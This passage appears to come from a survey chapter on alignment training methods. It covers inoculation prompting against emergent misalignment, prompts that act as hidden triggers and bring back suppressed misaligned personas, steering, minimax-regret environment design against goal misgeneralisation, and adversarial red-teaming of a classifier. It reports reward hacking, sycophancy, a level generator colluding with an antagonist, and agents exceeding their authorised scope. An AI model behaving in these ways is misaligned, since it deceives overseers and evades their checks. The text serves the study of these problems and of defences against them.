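Adding 5% of selected data reduced misaligned answers to general questions by 94.3% on average across four harmful datasets. This requires a little more training and one scoring pass over the candidates. But Dubiński and colleagues point out that this is still a form of data mixing, so it may hide misalignment in the same way.

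### Stopping early or retraining on good data

Developers can also try to stop fine-tuning before the model becomes misaligned. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) saved copies of large open models throughout training on insecure code. In the seven runs that became misaligned, the models had learned on average 93% of the coding task before misalignment appeared. In five of those runs, the last safe copy kept at least 90% of the skill. Stopping early usually sacrifices little of the skill, but it relies on a test that detects misalignment when it starts, and the fish-recipe model would have passed a test made up of general questions.

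More fine-tuning on good data seems to quickly repair a model that harmful data has already misaligned. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. Misalignment had almost vanished after 35 steps with four examples each. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned answers, although that model remained more likely to write insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts some doubt on how fast such repairs are. It also reported almost immediate realignment at first, but traced most of this to differences in reply length between the datasets. After the researchers equalised the lengths, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

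Dubiński and colleagues continued the repair for much longer, using up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest chat. GPT-4o then gave almost no misaligned answers without a system prompt. With the coding prompt, the rate was about ten times higher but still low, at 0.41%, and most of the misaligned answers were to two of the eight questions. The original GPT-4o had a rate of zero. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that much more misalignment remained in agentic tests, which shows that chat data can work less well when the harmful behaviour came from a different kind of task.

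### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

*Inoculation prompting* changes the prompts in the training data but keeps the harmful replies. Developers add an instruction that requests or permits the bad behaviour, train on the modified data as usual, and remove the instruction when they deploy the model.

Tan and colleagues first showed the idea on harmless traits. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions with answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. Without inoculation, the model learned both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. The instruction had already made Spanish likely, so training on Spanish answers changed the weights less. For example, if the model gives a Spanish word a probability of 1% under an ordinary prompt and 50% after the instruction, the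 loss on that word, −log p, falls from 4.6 to 0.7.

The researchers then used the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, reward hacking and unusual tastes. The prompt sharply reduced misalignment on all three, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour in each dataset. Prompts that do not describe the problem fail. On insecure code, for example, a prompt that mentioned subtle errors worked, but a similar one that mentioned only writing code did not.

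In a second paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a spurious feature. They trained a Llama model to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which reviews that mentioned ambience always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored lower. The test data reversed this pattern. Telling the model during training to give higher ratings to reviews that mention ambience recovered most of the accuracy lost to the spurious feature. Unlike group DRO and CBFT, the method needs no group labels and no clean dataset, but developers still have to know the feature well enough to describe it.

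The method also reduced reward hacking, toxic replies and *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users when they are wrong. Wichers and colleagues recommend testing candidate prompts before training and choosing one that strongly brings out the bad behaviour, since stronger prompts tend to inoculate better. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, no prompt brought out any reward hacking, because the model had not yet learned to follow instructions. Small changes in wording can matter. In the sycophancy test, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's answer was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond" that way. Adding an inoculation prompt to data without the bad behaviour usually did no harm, though it weakened instruction following in one case.

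*Countdown-Code* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two Qwen models with a sentence in the prompt that hinted at a loophole. The models exploited the loophole almost every time in training and almost never after the sentence was removed. This is a strong result, but the models had still learned to hack and did so when the prompt invited it.

### When the inoculation becomes a trigger

An inoculated model may behave well simply because the instruction used in training is missing. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, an online post, argues that part of the measured benefit comes from this learned dependence on the instruction, and that the size of this part varies with the set-up. Varying the wording of the prompts across training examples weakens the dependence, but often makes inoculation much less effective against the unwanted trait.

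Dubiński and colleagues looked for prompts that bring the behaviour back. They inoculated GPT-4.1 against insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt, then tried other system prompts. Even "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" led to substantial misalignment. The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on a model trained on secure code. Training on data that present insecure code as teaching material caused a related problem. After this training, GPT-4.1 gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the questions resembled the teaching requests. For GPT-4o, that figure was 0.3%.

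In the most extreme case, the training data mixed 90 answers matching Hitler's biography with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions shared a formatting instruction, and after training this instruction made the model call itself Hitler 31% of the time. When the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" was added during training, the formatting instruction alone rarely triggered the persona afterwards, but the formatting instruction and the inoculation prompt together triggered it almost every time. "When roleplaying, be funny!" brought it back in up to 90% of replies from some models and none from others. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could bring it back.

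These models differed only in their random seeds, and one of the ten runs failed to suppress the persona at all. A different inoculation prompt worked much better. It suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar prompts restored it. The experiment shows how badly inoculation can fail, but not how often developers should expect it to.

Choosing prompts also involves a trade-off. Dubiński and colleagues cite an experiment on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, in which the prompts that inoculated best were also the strongest triggers, with a near-perfect correlation. The selection rule that Wichers and colleagues recommend may therefore favour prompts that are dangerous if they, or similar prompts, appear in deployment.

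*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial way to find the triggers. Prompts bring back more of the suppressed behaviour when they produce internal activity closer to that of the inoculation context, and this similarity predicts a trigger's strength better than similarity of wording does. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) replaced the ordinary instruction with an invented marker word and found the same weakness. Every tested prompt containing the marker increased misalignment, and negating the instruction often failed to prevent this.

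### Training on the model's own replies and reasoning

In contrast to these findings, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic report that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in their reinforcement-learning runs, and that the company had begun using it to train its language model, Claude. Dubiński and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. One is that in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own replies (*on-policy* training), whereas most of their own experiments used replies from other sources.

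To test this, they trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with an inoculation prompt requesting them. When the training answers came from another model, 21.6% of GPT-4.1's later answers to the general questions were misaligned under the exact inoculation prompt. When GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself, this fell to 11.6%, and prompts with similar or opposite wording no longer triggered any misalignment. Training on its own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 substantially, but not Qwen3-32B.

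Another difference is that Anthropic's models reasoned in writing before they answered. Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on another model's wrong answers and the reasoning behind them, in which that model might say that the user wanted a wrong answer. The misalignment rate under the exact inoculation prompt was 3.1%, compared with 18.4% in an earlier experiment without reasoning. Some of this reduction must have another cause, because the rate was only 6.3% when they deleted the reasoning and kept the final answers.

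The behaviour itself may matter too. Reward hacking is less closely tied to malice than a Nazi persona is, so it may be easier to give it an innocent meaning through an instruction. *Shallow Beliefs* uses such an instruction, which explains that hacking helps developers find weak environments. But even in Anthropic's setting, when MacDiarmid and colleagues rewrote the prompts of finished episodes and fine-tuned a model on them, misalignment remained, especially in agentic tests. The production figures also come from tests without the inoculation prompt, so they do not measure how strong a trigger the prompt has become.

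Later experiments have had mixed results. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) closely followed the trivia experiment with Qwen3-32B and found only 3 misaligned answers among 721, consistent with the low rate Dubiński and colleagues reported for harmless cues with that model and dataset. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reduced the spread of misalignment to related prompts by combining inoculation with examples in which the model reports on itself. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) targets the trigger directly by restoring the inoculation prompt and training the model to reply as it would have without the prompt.

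### Adding a direction so that the weights need not learn it

*Preventative steering* works on a model's internal activity instead of its prompts. At each layer, a language model represents the text as a long list of numbers, its *activations*, and some traits correspond roughly to directions in the space of these numbers. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, describe how to find and use such a direction, called a *persona vector*:

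1. Have a model answer questions once with an instruction to show the trait, such as "evil", and once with an instruction to avoid it.
2. Average the activations over each set of replies. The difference between the averages is the persona vector v.
3. During fine-tuning, replace the activations h at one layer with h + εv, where ε sets the strength.
4. Remove the added vector after training.

A simplified example shows why adding evil during training can leave less of it afterwards. Let s be the amount of the trait that comes from the model's own weights and a the amount that best fits the training data. Suppose the loss is

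$$(s + \varepsilon - a)^2$$

Without steering, training moves s to a. With steering of strength ε, it moves s to a − ε, so the weights need not change if ε = a, and training pushes the trait below its starting level if ε is larger. Grant and colleagues measured such a reversal in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, where steering changed the gradient from increasing activity along the evil direction to decreasing it. Inoculation only brought this part of the gradient close to zero.

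Steering and inoculation protected the model about equally well. After fine-tuning on extremely evil replies, its score for evil was 91.7 out of 100 without protection, 33.3 with steering and 31.6 with inoculation. But when the model was already evil before this training, steering lowered its score by 61.0 points compared with unprotected training, while inoculation with a choice of three prompts lowered it by only 0.7. Inoculation with a single fixed prompt did somewhat better, but still much worse than steering. When the researchers removed the gradient's component along the evil direction, steering protected less well but inoculation worked as before, so the gradient cannot be the whole explanation.

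To measure how much steering and inoculation also suppress wanted behaviour, Grant and colleagues put every evil reply in capital letters, a harmless habit that the model should still learn. Without protection, 99.4% of the model's later text was in capitals. This fell to 50.8% with steering and 54.8% with inoculation, and stronger settings that blocked nearly all the evil behaviour also blocked the capitals. Both methods can therefore suppress useful behaviour that occurs alongside the harmful kind.

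Steering can also change behaviour it does not target. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) steered three models while fine-tuning them on data that taught either sycophancy or the invention of facts. General knowledge and coherence hardly changed, but even at the strongest setting the models still invented facts in at least 70% of cases, although steering was meant to suppress this. Steering had a larger effect on how often they complied with harmful requests. On one benchmark, compliance fell from 61.0% to 22.0% for a Llama model and from 91.2% to 6.3% for the largest Qwen model. Steering against sycophancy raised the Llama model's rate from 8.2% to 11.9%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small rise is weak evidence, but the larger changes show that knowledge tests alone cannot establish that steering is safe.

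### Removing a direction during fine-tuning

Ablation blocks the unwanted direction instead of supplying it. If v is a vector of length one that represents the concept, developers replace the activations during fine-tuning with

$$h' = h - (v^{\top}h)\,v$$

This subtracts the part of h that lies along v. If h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). Later layers receive no information along v, so training cannot use it to reduce the loss. Steering, by contrast, leaves the trait fully available during training.

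A softer version leaves the direction in place and penalises its use. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compares its results with two earlier methods that do this. In one, the misalignment had bypassed the penalty by the second pass through the data. In the other, training led the model to represent the trait along different directions. Completely removing a group of persona directions worked better, as the misalignment did not return during a second pass. It could still return through a direction outside that group, and the method can only remove concepts that developers have already located. Removal may also impair useful tasks that depend on the same directions.

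### The remedies on the same data

Kaczér and colleagues compared several remedies, including a KL penalty like the one used in RLHF, on four datasets of insecure code and bad legal, medical and security advice. The first two columns show the percentage of misaligned answers from the Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, averaged over the four datasets. The first column covers general questions, and the second covers questions on the subject of the training data. If a method still lets the model learn the narrow task, the second figure stays high. The last column shows the accuracy of a smaller Qwen model after reinforcement learning on harmless maths problems.

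| Method | General questions | Training subject | Maths accuracy after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 18.8 | 35.7 | 90.7 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 | 87.7 |
| Preventative steering | 0.8 | 22.8 | 38.3 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 34.6 | 91.0 |
| Random good data, 5% | 2.2 | 35.5 | 91.3 |
| Selected good data, 5% | 1.0 | 36.3 | not tested |

Steering was the most effective method against broad misalignment, but it ruined the reinforcement learning. The maths model, which had scored 66.3% before any training, learned nothing even when the steering was a fifth as strong. This is plausibly because in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own attempts, and one steered towards evil produces few good ones. Inoculation did much less for this small model than Tan and colleagues found with GPT-4.1, and Kaczér and colleagues report that it worked better in a model with 32 billion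 parameters. The KL penalty stopped the model from learning arithmetic in which the operators had swapped meanings, but it did not interfere with answering questions in Faroese.

All of these results except the maths scores come from single runs. The general questions also cannot measure how much misalignment would return with the right cue. Dubiński and colleagues did not test steering or KL penalties for such cues. The closest evidence for steering comes from Grant and colleagues, who changed the system prompt between training and testing. Most of the evil behaviour that had survived the defences then disappeared, so that behaviour was partly tied to the context in which the model had learned it.

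## Letting an adversary choose the training situations

A few training levels with the coin elsewhere helped the CoinRun agents, but developers can only add such levels deliberately if they already suspect which proxy goal an agent might learn. In *unsupervised environment design* (UED), an algorithm called the *adversary* instead keeps selecting training situations where the current policy falls furthest short of the best achievable result. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduced UED to help agents perform well in unfamiliar settings. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) examines whether UED can also stop agents from learning the wrong goal.

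### Levels where the two goals come apart

A *level* is one complete configuration of an environment, such as a maze with its walls, the agent's starting point and the position of a piece of cheese. Let V_R(π; z) be the average return that policy π earns in level z under the goal R, where the return is the total reward, with later rewards counting slightly less. The policy's regret in that level is its shortfall from the best possible policy:

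$$G_R(\pi; z) = \max_{\pi'} V_R(\pi'; z) - V_R(\pi; z)$$

An agent that earns 0.2 where 0.9 is possible has a regret of 0.7. If a wall encloses the cheese, the agent earns nothing, but its regret is zero because no policy could do better. Regret therefore gives a clear standard for poor performance. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralisation required a low reward without specifying how low.

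In a *non-distinguishing* level, every policy that is optimal for a proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal, so training there never discourages the proxy. In a *C-distinguishing* level, at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best return under the true goal. For example, a mouse's true goal might be to go to the cheese, and the proxy to go to the top-left corner. When the cheese is in that corner, the same shortest path is optimal for both goals. When it is elsewhere, the mouse can go to the corner and stay there without ever getting the cheese.

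A *proxy-distinguishing shift* occurs when distinguishing levels make up a share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the deployment levels. The shift is dangerous when α is close to zero and β is close to one.

### Two theorems

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises average return over the training levels. In practice it stops near the optimum instead of reaching it exactly, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask which policies lie within some small distance ε of the best. They assume for the first theorem that returns lie between 0 and 1. If α ≤ ε, they prove, there is a policy π that pursues the proxy optimally in use and satisfies both

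$$V_R(\pi; P_{\text{train}}) \ge \max_{\pi'} V_R(\pi'; P_{\text{train}}) - \varepsilon$$

and

$$V_R(\pi; P_{\text{use}}) < \max_{\pi'} V_R(\pi'; P_{\text{use}}) - \beta C$$

where P_train and P_use are the distributions of levels in training and in use. The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. This policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α.

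If 1% of the training levels are distinguishing, a policy that ignores the true goal in those levels loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may produce that policy. If 90% of the levels are distinguishing and the same policy loses more than 0.5 in each of them, its average loss is more than 0.45.

The alternative objective is *minimax regret*. It looks for the policy whose regret is smallest when an adversary chooses the distribution of levels:

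$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{P}\ G_R(\pi; P)$$

In the example, the adversary would select only distinguishing levels, where the regret averages more than 0.5, so the policy would train on the levels it handles badly. The adversary only has to find levels with high regret, which does not require identifying the proxy.

According to the second theorem, any policy within ε of the minimum worst-case regret also satisfies

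$$V_R(\pi; P_{\text{use}}) \ge \max_{\pi'} V_R(\pi'; P_{\text{use}}) - \varepsilon$$

The proof has two steps. First, the adversary could have chosen the distribution in use, so the policy's regret there cannot exceed its worst-case regret. Second, the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero, because a policy that can see the whole level can act optimally in every one. The share of distinguishing levels in training does not affect the guarantee. If the adversary only gets within η of the highest regret, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + η. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy within ε of the best under every possible distribution of levels must be within ε of the minimum worst-case regret.

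The first theorem shows only that average-return training can end with a misgeneralising policy, not that this is likely. The second covers only levels the adversary can choose, and it assumes the policy has nearly reached the minimax objective, which may not happen in practice.

The second theorem also assumes that the agent sees everything relevant about its level. If two levels look identical but require opposite actions, no policy can have zero regret in both, and the guarantee weakens. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) explains that training can also get stuck. Once the agent has reduced its worst-case regret as far as possible, the adversary keeps selecting levels where no improvement is possible, even if the agent could still improve on others. The paper proposes a stricter objective that only some minimax-regret policies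 meet. In its experiments, an algorithm based on this objective continued to learn where ordinary minimax-regret training stalled.

### From random levels to an adversary

*Domain randomisation*, where "domain" means the simulated world, is the standard way to train an agent for varied situations. Before each update, the algorithm generates a fresh batch of levels from a fixed distribution, lets the agent act in them and trains it on the results, which maximises average return. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) treats it as a special case of UED in which the adversary's objective scores every level equally, so the adversary chooses at random.

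An adversary that maximises regret has to estimate it, since the best possible policy is usually unknown. The first UED method, PAIRED, trained a second agent, the antagonist, and used the difference between the two agents' rewards as the estimate. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that the level generator, which received more reward when the antagonist beat the main agent, learned to collude with the antagonist instead of setting fair tests.

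Abdel Sadek and colleagues used two later methods that need no second agent. *Robust prioritised level replay* (PLR) keeps a buffer of 4,096 levels and alternates between searching and training:

1. In about two thirds of the cycles, generate new levels from the underlying training distribution and run the current policy in them without training it.
2. Estimate the policy's regret in each new level, and keep the levels with the highest estimates in the buffer.
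3. In the remaining cycles, draw levels from the buffer, train the policy on them and update their regret estimates. The draw favours levels with high regret and those that the agent has not played recently.

This method can find a rare level and replay it many times, but cannot create one. ACCEL, short for *adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels*, adds a fourth step. After each round of training, it copies the levels just used, makes 12 small random edits to each copy, and keeps the copies with high estimated regret. An edit might add a wall or move the mouse's starting point. As *Towards Agent-based Test Support Systems* (2025) explains, ACCEL assumes that a slight change to a level changes regret only gradually, so edited copies of a high-regret level are also likely to have high regret.

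Both methods can use either of two regret estimators. The *max-latest* estimator is the highest return the agent has earned in a level minus the current policy's average return there. It works in any environment. The *oracle-latest* estimator replaces the highest past return with the true maximum, which the researchers computed with a path-finding algorithm. Developers could rarely compute this maximum outside simple mazes, but using it shows how well the methods work when the maximum is known.

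### Three maze tasks

The experiments used three maze tasks on a 13 × 13 grid, adapted from those of Langosco and colleagues. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in the underlying training distribution from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, then tested each agent on distinguishing levels. The table shows how large the share had to be for domain randomisation to produce agents that pursued the intended goal.

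| Task | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share needed by domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | reach the cheese | reach the top-left corner | about 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | about 1% |
| Keys and Chests | open chests | collect keys as well as opening chests | about 10% |

With smaller shares of informative levels, the agents remained capable but pursued the proxy goal. They still did well on ordinary levels, but on the test levels they went to the corner or the dish, or collected more keys than they could use. A small share of informative levels is therefore not always enough, although 2% was enough in CoinRun.

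The regret-based methods usually needed far fewer distinguishing levels. In Cheese in the Corner, both methods generalised correctly with either estimator when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some combinations did so at lower shares. ACCEL with the oracle estimator was robust in all three tasks at every share above zero, including one level in 100,000. PLR with the max-latest estimator was the least robust overall. As the theory predicts, the adversaries chose distinguishing levels more often than they occur in the underlying distribution, except in Keys and Chests with the max-latest estimator.

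The regret-based methods could have done better because they used more computation. In the two cheese tasks, a run took about 80 minutes with a regret-based method and 40 with domain randomisation, because the regret-based agent also had to act in levels that it did not train on. To check this explanation, the researchers extended domain randomisation in Cheese on a Dish from 200 million to 1,500 million steps. When distinguishing levels made up 0.1% of training levels, the agents gradually stopped misgeneralising. At lower shares, the extra training brought diminishing returns, and most regret-based methods had done better within 200 million steps.

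The design of Cheese on a Dish also encouraged the wrong goal. The agent's input contained six copies of the map showing the dish and one of the map showing the cheese, which made the dish easier to learn from. With one copy of each, all the methods, including domain randomisation, were fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were rare. Adding copies of the dish map made domain randomisation much worse but had little effect on the regret-based methods. This evidence is useful because developers seldom know which features their system will learn most easily.

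Average scores can hide failures in particular levels. The researchers tested agents in one maze with the cheese in each of 122 positions. The more advanced methods produced agents that got the cheese in more of these positions, but some trained agents still failed in certain positions. The minimax guarantee requires low regret in every level, so those agents had not reached the theorem's objective.

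### When the regret estimate is wrong

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the max-latest estimator did worse than domain randomisation. The training levels mostly had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. With only 3 chests, the agent was unlikely to earn a high return by chance, so its best past return could be well below the true maximum. Suppose a level allows a return of 2.9, the agent's best attempt earned 2.0, and the current policy averages 1.9. The true regret is 1.0, but the estimate is only 0.1. The adversary would then pass over a level that the agent needs to train on. This seems to have hurt ACCEL more than PLR because ACCEL also fills its buffer with copies of the levels that the estimator scores highly.

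The bias is a particular problem for goal misgeneralisation. An agent that consistently pursues a proxy seldom achieves the intended result by accident, so its best past return stays low, and the max-latest estimator gives a low estimate of regret in the levels where the agent's goal is most clearly wrong. A mouse moving at random in a small maze will sometimes run into the cheese, but such accidents should become rarer in larger environments.

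Researchers have since worked on better estimates of regret. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, find that current approximations fail to identify challenging levels and that the problem grows with the size of the environment. Their new estimator outperformed existing ones and did particularly well in large environments when combined with a generator that receives more frequent feedback while building levels. *TRACED* (2025) adds a measure of how badly a learned model predicts what happens next in a level. Both papers aim to improve performance in unfamiliar levels generally, so it is not yet clear how much these estimators help when an agent is competent but has the wrong goal.

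Another option is to replace regret with *learnability*, which favours levels that the agent solves on some attempts but not others. This avoids having to know the maximum return. However, a mouse that always goes to the corner would never succeed in a level with the cheese elsewhere, so that level would have no learnability, however high its regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think learnability might still reduce goal misgeneralisation by bringing more distinguishing levels into training, but they note that nobody had studied this.

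### Why difficulty alone is a poor guide

An adversary could avoid estimating regret by simply choosing the levels where the agent earns least. The objective would then be to maximise the worst-case return:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P}\ V_R(\pi; P)$$

An agent may earn nothing in two mazes for different reasons. In the first, it hasn't yet learned a better policy that could earn 0.9. In the second, a wall encloses the cheese, so no policy can earn anything. An adversary that minimises return is equally likely to select either maze at first, and it will select the impossible one as soon as the agent starts to succeed in the other. An adversary that maximises regret selects the first maze, where the agent can learn something, because regret is 0.9 there and zero in the second. Group DRO has a weakness similar to that of minimising return, since its worst-case group may be one on which no model could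 do well.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy can be optimal for worst-case return and still misgeneralise. If some level allows only a return of zero, the worst case is zero for every policy, so every policy is optimal under this objective, however badly it does on other levels. They also tested this by replacing the regret estimate in PLR and ACCEL with the negative of the agent's return. In Cheese in the Corner, with most training distributions, about 80% of the levels in the adversary's buffer were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary training levels. The agents performed badly even in levels where the proxy and the true goal agreed, probably because they rarely received a reward to learn from.

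The same issue arises in other methods that generate tasks. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) describes the original use of asymmetric self-play in robotics, where one agent is trained to propose tasks and another to solve them, and the proposer earns a reward whenever the solver fails. Without a safeguard, the proposer can earn rewards by setting impossible tasks. *COvolve* (2026) also warns that minimising an agent's reward can produce tasks that are too difficult, and presents regret as a way to keep them solvable.

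### Correct rewards and the right range of levels

The theorems assume the true reward function is known. In the mazes, a program can always check whether the mouse has reached the cheese, but a developer's reward may be least reliable in the unusual situations that an adversary is likely to find. If the reward wrongly favours other behaviour there, a well-behaved agent will appear to have high regret, and the adversary will concentrate training on the error, as DRO does when it gives extra weight to examples with wrong labels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be misspecified in rare levels and suggest that future methods could treat the goal as uncertain there.

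The adversary must also be able to produce distinguishing levels. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so it could only multiply distinguishing levels that random generation had found. The researchers then allowed edits that moved the cheese to a random place or changed the numbers of keys and chests. ACCEL then filled much of its buffer with distinguishing levels and could prevent goal misgeneralisation even when the underlying distribution contained no distinguishing levels.

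Developers therefore need not know the proxy in advance, but they do have to make the relevant part of the situation adjustable. If the software always put the cheese in the corner, no search would expose a mouse that had only learned to go there. Regret-based methods may still help when the range of levels is too narrow. In a further experiment, the researchers restricted the cheese in distinguishing training levels to a square region around the corner, then tested agents with the cheese anywhere. The regret-based methods sometimes generalised correctly, while domain randomisation scored poorly whatever the size of the region. When developers cannot generate any distinguishing levels before deployment, they may need other approaches, such as having an agent ask an expert for help in unfamiliar situations.

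Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect minimax regret to become more useful as AI systems improve, because a more capable system would also be a better adversary and could find or construct rarer failures. This is plausible for the search, but greater capability would help less with specifying the reward, since someone would still have to decide how the system should behave in the situations the adversary finds.

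### Applications to language models

For a language model, a prompt can play the role of a level. Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, developed a method called eva, in which a *creator* produces training prompts and a *solver* learns to answer them. One round has four steps:

1. Sample several replies to each prompt from the current model, and score them with a reward model.
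2. Estimate the regret as the difference between the highest and the lowest score.
3. Draw prompts with a probability proportional to this difference, and have a language model write new variations of them.
4. Train the solver on replies to the new prompts, using an ordinary method such as DPO.

The researchers trained Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, and tested it on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 challenging user requests. After one round of DPO on ordinary prompts, its win rate was 51.6%. A further round with eva raised this to 60.1%, about the same as a further round with new human prompts (59.8%). The win rate was lower when the creator varied prompts chosen in other ways: 57.5% when they were chosen uniformly at random, 56.7% when they were those with the lowest average reward, which is close to choosing by difficulty, and 52.3% when the choice favoured those with the smallest difference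 between replies. As in the maze results, estimated regret was a better guide than difficulty, although the differences here were much smaller.

Arena-Hard measures how well a model follows instructions, not whether it has learned the intended goal. Ye and colleagues also treat the reward model as correct and keep it fixed, though they acknowledge that the creator may produce prompts unlike any the reward model was trained on. The estimate has a weakness similar to that of max-latest, because it can only compare replies that the model produces. If a model flattered the user in every sampled reply, the scores might be almost equal, and the creator would treat the prompt as uninformative even though an honest reply would have been much better.

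Other work applies the idea to agents. In *COvolve*, language models write code for both the environments and the policies that act in them, and the two compete. The method keeps a mixture of policies, not just the latest one, so that the result remains robust to earlier environments as well as new ones. *GenEnv* (2025) trains a simulator to generate tasks for a language-model agent, including tasks that require software tools. The simulator's reward is highest when the agent's success rate is close to a chosen target. Like learnability, this reward keeps tasks at a manageable difficulty, but it does not favour situations in which the agent reliably does the wrong thing.

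To use minimax regret for an alignment property, developers would need a reward that measures the property itself. For example, suppose an agent has learned "finish the task" instead of "finish the task within the authorised scope". If the reward depends only on completion, the agent will receive the maximum reward, and its measured regret will be zero in every situation, including those where it exceeds its authority. The adversary will therefore not favour those situations.

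## Training on inputs designed to cause failure

The adversary in the maze experiments could only choose among levels that a program can build. Language models and image classifiers also face inputs that someone has deliberately designed to make them fail, such as a harmful request in an unusual disguise. *Adversarial training* turns such inputs into training data through a loop:

1. Search for inputs on which the current model fails.
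2. Label each one with the right answer or the wanted reply.
3. Train the model on these examples, usually together with ordinary ones.
4. Search again, this time against the retrained model.

The fourth step matters because training on a fixed set of hard examples improves the model little once it handles them, whereas a new search can find inputs that still cause failure. The outcome depends heavily on which inputs the search covers, and each choice of search space rests on an assumption about which failures will occur in use.

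### Small changes to an input

Researchers first developed adversarial training for image classifiers, with an adversary that can change each picture only slightly:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p\,\le\,\epsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here δ_i is the change to picture x_i, and ε limits its size under the norm p. Under one common norm, no pixel may change by more than ε. For the inner maximum, gradient steps on the pixels raise the loss. For the outer minimum, gradient steps on the weights lower it. Like group DRO, this objective uses a worst case, but it has a separate one for each example.

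For example, a classifier might add up the features of a picture and answer "cow" if the total is positive. In one picture, a strong feature contributes 1 and a hundred faint ones contribute 0.02 each, so the total is 3. An adversary that can shift every feature by 0.05 can lower the total by 101 × 0.05 = 5.05, which reverses the answer. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has a total of 1 and can lose only 0.05, so its answer stays the same. Adversarial training therefore favours the classifier that uses only the strong feature, although the other has a larger total on the unaltered picture.

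The method assumes that failures in use will come from the same kinds of changes as those used in training, and that these changes don't alter the right answer. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tested an image classifier on 18 types of attack not included in its training. Some of the versions saved during adversarial training were more robust to these attacks than the classifier had been before it, but most were less robust. Adversarial training also typically lowers image models' accuracy on unaltered pictures.

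Text poses a further problem because no word lies halfway between two others, so an algorithm cannot improve a sentence by small gradient steps. Researchers can instead perturb the *embeddings* (the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model) or search among real texts.

### Failures that people write

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research let attackers write any text they liked. The researchers wanted to train systems that avoid even a single catastrophic failure. As a harmless stand-in, they used the task of continuing a story without injuring any character. One language model proposed the next sentence, and a classifier with 304 million parameters scored how likely it was to introduce an injury. If the score was above a threshold, the system rejected the sentence and generated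 another.

The first classifier learned from 166,210 labelled excerpts, based on fan fiction. Ziegler and colleagues then ran three rounds of attacks and retrained the classifier after each:

1. Contractors wrote passages with injuries that the classifier missed, which gave 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3, an early large language model, paraphrased these passages. The researchers kept 12,514 paraphrases that the classifier still accepted.
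3. Contractors rewrote passages with the help of a tool, which gave another 4,904 examples. The tool highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier's score. When a contractor clicked on a word, it listed plausible replacements, sorted by how much each would lower the score.

To compare the classifiers fairly, the researchers trained each on the same number of examples, removing some ordinary excerpts whenever they added a batch of new ones. Contractors took an average of 20 minutes to defeat the original classifier without the tool and 13 minutes with it. After the three rounds, they took 44 minutes without the tool and 26 minutes with it.

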